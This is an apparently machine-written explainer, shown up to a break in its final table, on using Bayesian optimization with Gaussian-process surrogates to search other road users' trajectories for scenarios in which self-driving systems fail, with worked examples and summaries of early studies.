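# Bayesian optimization over other road users' trajectories for testing self-driving systems

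## What is being tested, and what may the tester change?

Bayesian optimization over other road users' trajectories is a method for finding traffic situations in which a self-driving system fails. A tester takes a simulated situation, changes how a nearby car, bus or pedestrian moves, runs the self-driving software on the result and scores how badly it drove. The tester then uses a statistical model of the scores so far, usually a Gaussian process, to choose the next change. The method suits testers who can run the software only a limited number of times and cannot inspect its internal workings.

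Road testing cannot replace this kind of search. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that a system would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that it is 20% safer than an average human driver. Recordings of ordinary traffic are not enough either, because they seldom contain imminent collisions or emergency manoeuvres (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026, *CriticalScenes*). In simulation, a tester can stage these dangerous moments directly, as often as computing resources allow.

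### From sensors to a planned path

The *driving system*, or stack, is all of the software under test, which turns raw sensor data into a planned path. The vehicle it controls is the *ego vehicle*. In the typical design that Zhong and colleagues describe, the data come from cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses). A detection module turns the data into a list of objects and their positions. A forecasting module predicts where each object will be over the next few seconds, and a planning module picks a path and speed for the ego vehicle that avoid those predicted positions. A controller then converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

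Each module works from the output of the one before it. Suppose a car in the next lane begins to move into the ego vehicle's lane while a van hides half of it. If the detection module places the car half a metre too far from the ego vehicle's lane, the forecast may show it staying in its own lane. The planner, which has no other information about the car, will then hold the ego vehicle's speed, and the ego vehicle will hit the car even though the plan was reasonable given its input.

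Not every early error ends this way. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, describe a sudden glare that makes the camera software miss a vehicle in a single frame. The tracking software, which follows objects from frame to frame, will very likely compensate for the missed detection. They add that an uncorrected error may do no harm unless the traffic situation is already tight, for instance because the vehicle ahead is close. A half-metre detection error matters when that vehicle is 8 metres away, but probably not when it is 60 metres away. Tests of a single module are easy to scale, as Zhong and colleagues say, but they miss these interactions, which is the main reason to test the whole chain.

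A crash in San Francisco on 23 March 2023 followed this pattern. A driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi unit, ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, at about 10 miles per hour. According to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, the bus had pulled out from a stop ahead of the car and then halted, which is ordinary behaviour for a bus. The car's sensors had picked up the front section and then lost it behind the rear one. The car's software forecast that the rear section would follow the path it had predicted for the hidden front section, so the car braked too late for the rear section's actual movement. Cruise recalled the software in 300 vehicles (Claims Journal, 2023).

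A tester would be unlikely to write a test for that crash by hand. According to Cruise, it required particular positions for both vehicles, a particular speed, and a bus that slowed within a few seconds of its front section disappearing from view. The fleet had driven over a million miles without a human driver and had no other collision of this type, and simulations indicated that even very similar situations would hardly ever produce one.

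### A run and its score

A *scenario* is a map, a set of starting positions and the motion of all actors over a few seconds. An *actor* is any other road user whose motion the tester may change. Zhong and colleagues list other things testers can vary: road layout, signs and signals, temporary changes such as roadworks, and weather and light. A search over trajectories changes only how the actors move.

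The tester has *black-box access*, meaning they can run the driving system and score its output without using its code, its weights or its gradients (the derivatives that would show directly which small changes in the traffic make the output worse). *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) applies the term both to systems with unknown internals and to systems too complex to reason about, such as a neural network with millions of weights. A company may well therefore treat its own driving system as a black box. With black-box access, the tester learns about the system only by running it. One simulated run on one candidate scenario is a *query*, and the *query budget* is the number of runs, or the amount of computing time, available to the tester.

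After each query the tester computes an *objective*, a single number that is higher when the driving system did worse. Recording only whether there was a crash would be simplest, but nearly every run would score zero, leaving the tester with no hint of where to look. For collision avoidance, Corso and colleagues name the distance at closest approach as a common measure. They minimise a cost instead of maximising a score, which only reverses the sign. By this measure, a run that left half a metre to spare ranks as worse driving than one that left five metres.

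The tester also has to decide what counts as a failure. When a car merged ahead of the ego vehicle, *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) counted a failure if the time to collision fell below half a second, whether or not the cars touched. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed.

### Open loop and closed loop

In an *open-loop* test, the driving system plans once and the tester scores that plan. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) gave each driving system one second of lidar data and played the resulting five-second plan forward alongside the other actors' paths. In a *closed-loop* test, the ego vehicle drives the first part of its plan, the simulator produces new sensor data from the new position, and the system plans again. In the simulator that *RECAST* (2026) presents, one closed-loop run has 32 planning cycles over 16 seconds.

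Other road users do not necessarily react to the ego vehicle in a closed-loop test. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the ego vehicle gets fresh simulated sensor data, but the other road users follow recorded paths whatever it does. Similarly, an actor whose motion the tester writes out in advance carries it out even where a human driver would have braked.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give different results for the same situation. In open loop, a plan to hold speed for five seconds may be scored as a collision with a merging car, though in closed loop the system would have received new data on that car half a second later and might have slowed down. A system can also pass in open loop and fail in closed loop, because small deviations build up when it has to continue from the position its earlier plans put it in.

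Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for eight driving systems on two benchmarks, Bench2Drive and NAVSIM. Bench2Drive is closed loop. In NAVSIM the system plans once without feedback, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes NAVSIM's first version as open loop. The overall scores ranked the eight systems in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.90). The correlation for the collision part of the open-loop score was only 0.45, but all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that part, so there was little difference to rank. Theocharous and colleagues found that extra training on dangerous scenes improved one planner, UniAD, substantially in open loop but only modestly in closed loop. Open-loop tests remain in use largely because they are much faster.

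### Why each query takes time

Because the driving system takes raw sensor data rather than object positions as its input, moving the merging car one metre to the left takes more than editing one number. The recorded lidar points still show the car in its old place, so the simulator has to delete them, fill in the background that the car used to hide, insert the car at its new position and remove whatever it now hides. It must repeat this for every frame of the input in every query.

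In open loop, the ego vehicle's path up to the moment of planning is fixed, so the AdvSim tests of Wang and colleagues could compute the background once and reuse it. A search of 75 queries took 0.06 GPU-hours, or about three seconds per query. Closed-loop testing takes more compute because the ego vehicle's path depends on its decisions, and every sensor's viewpoint moves with it. *SaLF* (Chen, Haines and colleagues, 2025) reports that an older family of neural rendering methods runs at one to two frames per second, for vehicles that carry over 20 sensors. At that speed, a run of 32 planning cycles with one frame from each of 20 sensors per cycle needs 640 frames and takes between five and eleven minutes. The *SaLF* method renders more than 50 camera frames or 600 lidar frames per second, so the same run would take seconds.

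Rendering is therefore becoming less of an obstacle, but the driving system and vehicle physics still have to run. On one desktop machine, Sorokin and colleagues needed about 28 seconds per query for a merging car in a detailed simulator, and about 320 seconds per query for a motorway scenario with a different driving system and simulator.

The evidence suggests that leaving out the sensors is risky. A faster simulator gave the driving system the true positions of obstacles and used simpler vehicle physics, which together halved the time per query. Six searches with it, totaling 3,675 queries, found no failures that also occurred in the detailed simulator. Six searches in the detailed simulator, with the same computing time, found 772 failures in 1,920 queries. Because the faster simulator combined both simplifications, the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the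 missing sensors and how much from the simpler physics.

### Writing a cut-in as numbers

The running example is a *cut-in*, in which a car in the neighbouring lane moves into the ego vehicle's lane a short way ahead. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) found 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo's self-driving cars in recorded traffic. The median gap was 7.58 metres when the other car crossed into the lane. In one cut-in that they replay as representative, the other car starts 12 metres ahead, takes 2.5 seconds to change lanes and brakes as it merges. Once it is fully in the lane, the gap is 5 metres and the Waymo car is closing at 4.4 metres per second, giving a time to collision of 1.1 seconds. The Waymo car slows, and within three seconds the time to collision is back above 3 seconds.

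A tester could describe a family of such cut-ins with two numbers: when the lane change starts (say, between 0 and 3 seconds into the scenario) and how hard the car then brakes (say, between 0 and 6 metres per second squared). Everything else follows a fixed template. Each scenario in the family is then a point in a rectangle, and the objective assigns a value to each point. Each number that the search may vary is a *dimension*, so this search has two.

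A description this short depends on strong assumptions. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (2019) also describes a cut-in with two numbers, the gap and the speed difference when it happens, and assumes that the car that cuts in keeps a constant speed afterwards. That rules out the braking in the Waymo replay, during which the closing speed rose from 3.0 to 4.4 metres per second.

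de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, measured how much such assumptions matter. They took 362 real cut-ins from German motorways, simulated each at ten following distances with four simple driver models, and then repeated the exercise after reducing each cut-in to a handful of numbers. One version used three speeds, much as UN Regulation 157 does, the rule for approving automated lane-keeping systems. Its failures only partly matched those from the real motions. Adding the car's average acceleration as a fourth number improved the match. Treating the lane change as instantaneous, which saves a number, mostly made the match worse, because the ego vehicle then has less time to react and fails tests that it would otherwise pass.

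The tester can instead specify the whole motion by setting an acceleration value and a steering value at every time step. Five seconds of motion in half-second steps takes 20 numbers, two for each of the 10 steps. With steps of a tenth of a second, it takes 100 numbers. This allows the car to hesitate, brake halfway across the line or drift back into its own lane.

Testers can use the *kinematic bicycle model*, which treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel, to turn the values into a path. The model starts from a position, a heading and a speed. At each step, the acceleration changes the speed and the steering angle sets how tightly the path curves. Speed and curvature together determine how fast the heading changes, and the car moves forward along its heading. A car at 15 metres per second that steers along a curve of 100 metres' radius for half a second turns by about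 4 degrees. If it then straightens the wheel, it moves sideways at roughly 1.1 metres per second and takes about three seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide. The model is approximate because it ignores tyre slip and other forces, but it never produces a sideways hop or a turn on the spot, as editing the positions directly could.

A path that a car can follow may still make an absurd test, for instance if the car drives across a pavement to reach the ego vehicle. Testers therefore set bounds on the list of numbers that describes a change to an actor's path or speed, and discard motions that leave the road or hit other actors. A *trajectory perturbation* is a change that stays within these limits.

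### The search problem

Write $\delta$ for a perturbation, $\Delta$ for the set of permitted perturbations and $J(\delta)$ for the objective after one run of the driving system on the altered scenario. With a budget of $N$ queries, the tester looks for

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta \in \{\delta^{(1)},\dots,\delta^{(N)}\}} J(\delta), \qquad \delta^{(k)} \in \Delta \ \text{ for } k = 1,\dots,N.$$

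The result $\delta^{*}$ is the worst scenario among those tried, but may not be the worst in $\Delta$. How close it comes depends on how the tester uses the scores of earlier queries to choose each $\delta^{(k)}$.

The simplest rule ignores those scores and draws every perturbation at random. This works well enough when failures are common. If failures fill only a fraction $p$ of the permitted set, random draws need $1/p$ queries on average to find one, and the chance of finding at least one in $N$ queries is $1-(1-p)^N$. With one failure per thousand scenarios, 75 queries give a 7% chance. Finding a failure takes 1,000 queries on average, or nearly 8 hours at 28 seconds each and almost four days at 320 seconds. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) also states that random sampling and trying every combination of values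 both typically need a prohibitive number of runs.

Random trials also make no use of the results of earlier queries. Suppose that a cut-in starting at 1.2 seconds with firm braking left the ego vehicle half a metre, and one starting at 2.8 seconds with light braking left it six metres. The next random draw is as likely to fall near the harmless case as near the close call. Bayesian optimization uses all the scores so far to estimate the objective across the whole rectangle, and places the next query where the estimate is high or very uncertain.

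## How does Bayesian optimization choose the next test?

Bayesian optimization alternates between running a slow simulation and doing a fast calculation to choose the next one. In that calculation, a *surrogate model*, which is a statistical model fitted to the scores so far, predicts the objective for scenarios the tester has not run. An *acquisition function* then uses those predictions and their uncertainties to choose the next scenario. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, traces the idea to the 1960s and recommends it for objectives that take minutes or hours to evaluate and have fewer than 20 parameters.

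### The loop

The tester begins with a batch of initial tests, because a model without data cannot distinguish one scenario from another. The batch should cover the whole permitted set. Testers often choose it by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into as many equal slices as there are tests and uses each slice once. For example, ten cut-ins would have ten different braking rates and ten different start times, one in each tenth of the range from 0 to 3 seconds. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* gives a rule of thumb of two to five initial tests per parameter. In AdvSim, Wang and colleagues used 20 of their 75 queries for this stage.

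In each later round, the tester fits the surrogate to all the scores so far and finds the scenario where the acquisition function is highest. They then run the driving system on that scenario, score the run and add the result to the data.

Finding the highest point of the acquisition function is also an optimization problem, but each evaluation takes only arithmetic. The surrogate also has derivatives, which black-box access to the driving system does not provide. Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026), in *BO-Arena*, describe the standard procedure, which is to compute the acquisition function for many candidates, keep the best few, and follow the gradient uphill from each.

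The loop usually stops when the query budget runs out, though a tester who needs only one failure can stop at the first. The tester then reports the highest-scoring scenario tested. Frazier also allows reporting the point with the highest predicted score, but a tester who wants to show engineers a failure will normally want one that actually occurred.

### A prediction with an uncertainty

The surrogate is nearly always a Gaussian process, although other models, such as random forests, can fill the role. A *Gaussian process* treats the unknown scores as random variables, such that the scores of any finite set of scenarios follow a joint normal distribution. A function called the *kernel* sets how strongly the scores of two scenarios vary together. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

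$$k(\delta,\delta') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{(\delta_i-\delta_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of a score before any tests. The *length scale* $\ell_i$ is the distance in parameter $i$ over which scores stay similar. Scores one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.14 at two length scales and 0.01 at three. If the length scale for the starting time is 0.6 seconds, a cut-in at 1.8 seconds is a good guide to one at 2.0 seconds and almost no guide to one at 0 seconds.

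The squared-exponential kernel describes an extremely smooth objective, with derivatives of every order. Matérn kernels have an extra parameter that controls roughness. BoTorch, an open-source library from Meta, includes both types and describes its Matérn kernel as well suited to problems with few parameters and a lot of noise.

After $n$ tests, the standard rules for conditioning normal variables give a predicted mean and variance for every candidate $\delta$. For a prior mean of zero, Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, write them as

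$$\mu_n(\delta) = \mathbf{k}_n(\delta)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}_n+\sigma_\varepsilon^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}_n,$$

$$s_n^2(\delta) = k(\delta,\delta)-\mathbf{k}_n(\delta)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}_n+\sigma_\varepsilon^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_n(\delta).$$

Here $\mathbf{y}_n$ is the list of scores, $\mathbf{K}_n$ is the table of kernel values between every pair of tested scenarios, and $\mathbf{k}_n(\delta)$ lists the kernel values between the candidate and each tested scenario. The noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ measures how much the score would vary if the tester reran the same scenario, and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix.

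The mean is a weighted sum of the observed scores, with weights that depend on where the tests lie. Each test reduces the variance from its initial value, mostly near that test. The scores do not appear in the variance formula, so for fixed kernel settings, the uncertainty at a candidate depends only on where the tester has already tested.

### Choosing between two cut-ins by hand

Suppose only the starting time of the cut-in varies, and the tester rescales its range from 0–3 seconds to 0–1. The prior has mean 0, variance 1 and a length scale of 0.2 (0.6 seconds), and there is no noise. The tester has run two cut-ins. The one at 0.2 scored 0 (unremarkable), and the one at 0.6 scored 1 (a close call).

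The two tests are two length scales apart, so their correlation is $e^{-2} = 0.135$. Multiplying the inverse of the two-by-two table $\mathbf{K}_2$ by the scores gives a weight of −0.138 for the kernel value with the test at 0.2, and 1.019 for the kernel value with the test at 0.6. A candidate at 0.7 has kernel values of 0.044 and 0.882 with these tests, so its predicted mean is

$$0.044\times(-0.138)+0.882\times 1.019 = 0.89.$$

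The variance formula gives 0.215, so the standard deviation is 0.46. At 1.0, the far end of the range, the same steps give a mean of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.99, which is almost what it was before any tests.

The *upper confidence bound* rule adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean,

$$U_n(\delta)=\mu_n(\delta)+\kappa\, s_n(\delta),$$

and the tester runs the candidate with the highest total.

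| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | Upper bound, $\kappa=1$ | Upper bound, $\kappa=3$ | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (2.1 seconds) | 0.89 | 0.46 | 1.36 | 2.29 | 0.137 |
| 1.0 (3.0 seconds) | 0.14 | 0.99 | 1.13 | 3.11 | 0.105 |

With the same data and model, the choice of next test depends on $\kappa$, which sets how much the tester values uncertainty. With $\kappa = 1$, the tester runs the cut-in at 0.7, right beside the close call. This is *exploitation*, which means testing where scores are probably high. With $\kappa = 3$, the tester runs the cut-in at 1.0, which has a low predicted score but lies two length scales from the nearest test. This is *exploration*, which means testing where the model has little information. The choice switches at a $\kappa$ of about 1.43.

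A real search would consider every point between 0 and 1, not just these two. The upper bound is then highest near 0.77 with $\kappa = 1$ and near 0.90 with $\kappa = 3$, so the larger multiplier still puts the next test further from the close call.

With $\kappa = 0$ the tester would follow the mean alone and run a cut-in at about 0.607. They would learn almost nothing, because that is only 0.02 seconds later than a cut-in they have already run. Srinivas and colleagues call this rule "too greedy too soon" because it tends to get stuck on minor peaks. Always choosing the most uncertain candidate explores too much, because it uses tests on regions that are clearly harmless.

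Srinivas and colleagues proved that if $\kappa$ grows slowly during the search, the average gap between the best possible score and the scores of the queries shrinks towards zero with high probability. Their basic result assumes that the objective is a random draw from the Gaussian process that the tester uses. For a list of 1,000 candidates and 90% confidence, their formula for $\kappa$ gives about 5.9 at the 50th query. Wang and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 3 in AdvSim.

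*Expected improvement*, which Frazier calls the most commonly used acquisition function, needs no such multiplier. Let $J^{*}_n$ be the highest score so far. A new run improves on it by $J(\delta)-J^{*}_n$ if that is positive, and by zero otherwise. The average of this improvement over the predicted distribution is

$$\mathrm{EI}_n(\delta)=\big(\mu_n(\delta)-J^{*}_n\big)\,\Phi(z)+s_n(\delta)\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu_n(\delta)-J^{*}_n}{s_n(\delta)},$$

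where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. In the example, 0.7 comes out ahead of 1.0, but not by much. The cut-in at 1.0 has a much lower mean, but its wide uncertainty leaves a reasonable chance of a large improvement.

Expected improvement has weaknesses in practice. *A hierarchical expected improvement method for Bayesian optimization* (2019) warns that, when the tester estimates the variance $\sigma_f^2$ from the data in the standard way, the search favours exploitation too heavily over exploration. *Unexpected Improvements to Expected Improvement for Bayesian Optimization* (Ament, Daulton and colleagues, 2023) points out that the function is also hard to maximise because its computed value vanishes across many regions. For instance, at a candidate whose mean lies 40 standard deviations below the best score, the true value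 is positive, but double-precision arithmetic rounds it to zero, so an optimizer that starts there has no slope to follow. The paper's replacement, LogEI, uses the logarithm of expected improvement, which stays finite.

Suppose the tester runs the cut-in at 1.0, the edge of the range, and it scores 0.3. The prediction at 0.8, halfway between the tests at 0.6 and 1.0, then moves from 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.79 to 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.59. If $\kappa$ stays at 3, the update brings the next query back towards the close call, to around 0.78.

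### Fitting the length scales

The example took the length scale as known. In practice the tester estimates it from the scores, together with $\sigma_f^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The usual criterion is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability density of the observed scores under a Gaussian process with those settings:

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}_n)=-\frac{1}{2}\mathbf{y}_n^{\top}\mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{y}_n-\frac{1}{2}\log|\mathbf{K}|-\frac{n}{2}\log 2\pi,\qquad \mathbf{K}=\mathbf{K}_n+\sigma_\varepsilon^2\mathbf{I}.$$

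The term containing the scores lowers the total when nearby tests have very different scores but the length scale is long. The determinant term lowers the total when the length scale is short, because the model then spreads its probability over many possible patterns of scores.

Two tests are far too few to estimate the length scale. For the scores of 0 and 1 in the example, a length scale of 1.0 has about a seventh of the likelihood of 0.2, so the data are evidence against a very long one. But the likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.2 are within a hundredth of a percent of each other. The choice between them matters because, with a length scale of 0.02, a test gives almost no information about cut-ins that start more than a fifth of a second earlier or later.

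If the data don't determine the length scale, the tester can put a *prior* on it, a distribution that favours plausible values, and maximise the likelihood multiplied by the prior. A more thorough method, which Frazier calls fully Bayesian, averages the predictions over many plausible settings instead of choosing one.

Usually each parameter has its own length scale. If braking hardly affects the score, its fitted length scale is long, and a test at one braking rate informs the predictions for all the others. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) note in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* that the likelihood typically has several peaks and that the choice of prior can greatly affect performance. They also show that when the length scales are too short, the model has information only very close to its tests, and expected improvement leads to new tests very close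 to the best one so far. The search becomes local even though most of the space is still unexplored.

A good prior matters most when there are many parameters. Doumont and colleagues compared methods on six benchmark problems with many parameters, none of them a driving test. They found that a plain Gaussian process with a suitable length-scale prior and the LogEI acquisition function was still among the best, and they see no compelling evidence that more complex surrogates do better.

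Fitting the length scales requires a new factorisation of the $n \times n$ matrix $\mathbf{K}$ for every setting tried. Each factorisation takes about $n^3/3$ multiplications, so doubling the number of tests multiplies the work by eight. For 75 tests that is about 140,000 multiplications, which a computer does in well under a millisecond. Even if the tester tries 200 settings before each of AdvSim's 55 later queries, the total is about 1.5 billion multiplications, which take roughly a second. With the number of tests typical of driving simulation, the simulator therefore takes far more computing time than the fitting. At 100,000 tests, the matrix alone would fill 80 gigabytes of memory.

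### What a collision does to the model

These predictions are reliable only if scores vary as smoothly as the kernel describes and at a similar rate throughout the space, and if the noise has a known, constant variance. Collisions can violate all of these assumptions.

Suppose the score is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and a cut-in at 0.55 just misses the ego vehicle while one at 0.60, which starts 0.15 seconds later, hits it. With the length scale still at 0.2, the formulas fit a steep slope to this jump and extend it in both directions. They predict a score of 2.7 at 0.8 and −2.1 at 0.35, each with a standard deviation of 0.59. If every later cut-in crashes and every earlier one misses, the true scores there are 1 and 0, about three standard deviations or more from the predictions. A much shorter length scale would remove the error, but each test would then give almost no information about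 the rest of the range.

Bayesian optimization can fail to find the minimum quickly even when the objective has no jumps, only sharp corners. In *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) minimized the larger of a sine and a cosine, a curve with sharp corners where the two waves cross. When they fitted a single Gaussian process to five initial points, part of the true curve lay outside the model's 95% band. In 5 of 15 repetitions, the search with a single model did not settle on the minimum within 50 queries. When they modelled the sine and the cosine separately and then took the larger prediction, all 15 searches settled on it in about five queries.

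The same remedy applies to a driving test that combines several requirements, such as keeping a safe gap and staying in the lane. The tester can fit one Gaussian process to the gap and another to the sideways position, then combine the predictions. Ghosh and colleagues tried this on a standard control problem in which a weak car has to climb out of a valley. For one of the two controllers, separate models found far more failures than either random sampling or a single Gaussian process fitted to the combined score. The single Gaussian process found fewer failures in 200 queries than 200 random draws, although its worst failure was more severe on average.

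Collisions also make the score change much faster in some regions than in others. Suppose the score is based on the smallest gap between the vehicles. Shifting a cut-in by a tenth of a second makes little difference when it happens far ahead of the ego vehicle, but near a collision the same shift may determine whether the planner brakes in time. Once the vehicles touch, the gap is zero, so a scrape and a full-speed impact receive the same score. A single length scale will be too short for these flat regions or too long for the steep region between them.

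Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, which used a grid of 3,420 cut-ins described by two numbers. They were modelling the difference in accident probability between the vehicle under test and a stand-in driving model, and they expected it to change much faster in some parts of the grid than in others. They therefore sorted the cut-ins into two classes, according to whether the stand-in model had wrongly estimated how critical they were, and fitted a separate Gaussian process to each class. Because the sorting is uncertain, the final prediction averages the predictions of the two Gaussian processes, weighted by the probability of each class.

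The noise level determines how closely the model follows each score. If repeated runs of the same scenario varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, the prediction at 0.6 in the worked example would be 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.45, instead of exactly 1. The formulas assume the same noise level for every scenario. But if the driving system's timing varies slightly between runs, a borderline cut-in will sometimes cause a collision and sometimes not, while a harmless one will score about the same every time.

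Bayesian optimization can still be useful when the objective is not smooth. Wang and colleagues report that AdvSim's score did not vary smoothly with the perturbation, and they think this is why methods that estimate gradients from runs did worse. Bayesian optimization still did best of the five search methods they compared.

### Distance instead of crash or no crash

A graded score, such as the smallest distance between the vehicles, removes some of these difficulties. The score changes gradually as tests get closer to a collision, so after a near miss the model predicts more danger for similar trajectories, even if the tester hasn't seen a crash yet.

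If the score only recorded whether a crash occurred, both cut-ins in the worked example would score 0 and the predicted mean would be 0 everywhere. The search would just spread its queries through the space until the first crash.

*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* tested a motorway planner by varying the speeds of two vehicles and the distance between them. When the score recorded only whether the planner's software could find a plan, the queries scattered across the whole space until one happened to hit a failure. With a score that measured how far the ego vehicle moved sideways, the queries soon concentrated on large speed differences, where the ego vehicle overtook and moved furthest sideways.

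Crash-or-no-crash results are more useful for mapping where crashes begin than for finding the worst case. Zhong and colleagues describe a study that uses a Gaussian process to model the probability of a collision when a vehicle cuts in ahead of a car with adaptive cruise control. Each new test uses a cut-in with an estimated collision probability near 50%, where the model is most uncertain.

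## What did the first studies search over, and what failures did they find?

In 2016, Zhong and colleagues report, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues trained neural networks as surrogate models to predict the scores of candidate scenarios for a collision-warning system, and dropped the unpromising ones. Over the next few years, many studies looked for dangerous scenarios, but few used Bayesian optimization. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 86 papers on the subject from 2017 to 2020. Of the 32 studies in detailed simulators that Zhong and colleagues compared, only three used Bayesian optimization, all from 2018 or 2019. Eleven used evolutionary algorithms, which keep the most dangerous scenarios from each round, then mix and randomly alter them to make the next.

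### Looking for a boundary instead of the worst case

The largest of these early searches tested an underwater vehicle. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) describes a tool for naval test ranges that looks for *performance boundaries*, places in parameter space where a small change to the scenario changes the outcome, for instance from a completed mission to a collision. Mullins argues that engineers learn little from runs in which the vehicle will almost surely succeed or fail, and that an optimizer tends to refine one bad case while leaving most of the space unexplored. Mullins also published a conference paper on the approach in 2017 and a journal paper with Stankiewicz, Hawthorne and Gupta in 2018.

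A boundary search needs its own acquisition function. The Gaussian process version of the tool rates each candidate by

$$A_n(\delta)=\left|\nabla\mu_n(\delta)\right|^{g}\,s_n(\delta)^{v},$$

which multiplies the slope of the predicted score by its uncertainty. The exponents $g$ and $v$ set how much each factor counts. A candidate in the middle of a flat region gets a low rating even if the model predicts disaster there. The rating is high where the outcome seems to change quickly and the tester has not yet run anything close by.

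The main experiment used a simulated mission with 18 parameters, including the start time (which determined the tidal current), the time window for transmitting data, and the positions of five obstacles and a no-go area. The search covered only layout and timing, because no parameter described another moving vehicle.

Mullins submitted a million runs chosen by the adaptive method and another million spread evenly through the space. Removing invalid scenarios left about 883,000 of the adaptive runs and 850,000 of the evenly spread ones. A Gaussian process could not have handled that many, since the matrix for 850,000 tests would fill almost 6 terabytes. Mullins therefore used a simpler surrogate, based on a candidate's distance from its nearest tested neighbours and how much their outcomes differ. The method is related to Bayesian optimization and follows the same loop, but without a Gaussian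 process.

The gains were modest for so many runs. The share of samples on the most common boundary fell by 20%, while the share on the others grew by at least half. Samples lay about 10% closer to a boundary on average. In one pair of nearly identical scenarios, the vehicle took the same path until it met a barrier, which it got past in only one of them. Mullins attributes this to a well-known weakness of the steering method, in which goals attract the vehicle and obstacles repel it, so it can get stuck between them. The software also had deliberately poor decision-making, to produce a wider mix of outcomes, so its failures are evidence about the search method and not about any vehicle in service.

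The tool later supplied scenarios for tests of a real vehicle in the water. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) studied the same kind of vehicle in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*.

Other studies looked for the boundary between passing and failing in car tests. Zhou and del Re (2018) ran the cut-in search described earlier, which placed its tests where a collision was about 50% likely. They used CarMaker, a commercial simulator, and varied the other car's starting position, speed and lane-change duration, according to Zhong and colleagues. In *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019) fitted a Gaussian process classifier, which predicts the probability of a pass or a fail, to test results for a car approaching a traffic jam.

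*Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* (2021) points out that a surrogate has to predict well across a larger part of the space to map a boundary than to find a single failure, and that it has to be precise at the boundary itself. A classifier also needs examples of both passes and failures before it can start.

### Starting conditions: a pedestrian behind parked cars

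In *Identification of Test Cases for Automated Driving Systems Using Bayesian Optimization*, Gangopadhyay, Khastgir and colleagues (2019) looked for outright failures in a low-speed automated vehicle designed to drive itself in a limited area without human backup. They modelled the vehicle in CarMaker and treated it as a black box. In the test scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind parked cars, and the vehicle has to avoid a collision.

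They chose what to vary with a hazard analysis called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis. The analyst starts from the accidents to prevent, draws the system as a set of control loops, and asks how each control action could become unsafe. An action might be missing, unwanted, badly timed, or of the wrong duration. Here the unsafe action was braking too gently after detecting the pedestrian. The analysis supplied the pass criterion (no collision) and four parameters with ranges:

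- the vehicle's speed, from 40 to 60 km/h
- the pedestrian's speed, from 5 to 20 km/h
- the pedestrian's crossing angle, from 0 to 10 degrees
- the vehicle's deceleration once it brakes, from 3 to 6 metres per second squared

Only two of these describe the pedestrian. The deceleration is a property of the vehicle under test, so the search was partly over the system's design.

To turn a pass criterion into an objective, they write each condition as a number that is negative when the system violates it. One of their examples is a rule that speed must stay below 10 km/h when the fuel level is under 20%. The score is the larger of (fuel − 0.2) and (10 − speed), which is negative only if the fuel is low and the car is too fast. They model each part separately, as Ghosh and colleagues had done. Differences in units can distort such a score. With an empty tank, 11 km/h and 50 km/h both score −0.2,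 so the score doesn't guide the search toward the worse violation.

The pedestrian test was scored on distance alone, with 0 when the pedestrian was at the edge of a five-metre safety margin and −5 at a collision. The search used expected improvement to minimise the score. The paper plots one search of 22 runs, with the deceleration held at 3 metres per second squared. The first four columns below show the failing cases it lists. The last column, calculated from those figures, gives the speed the vehicle would still have after braking over 15 metres, the range of the simulated radar.

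| Vehicle speed (km/h) | Pedestrian speed (km/h) | Crossing angle (degrees) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Speed left after 15 metres (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58.1 | 17.8 | 4.6 | 3 | 47 |
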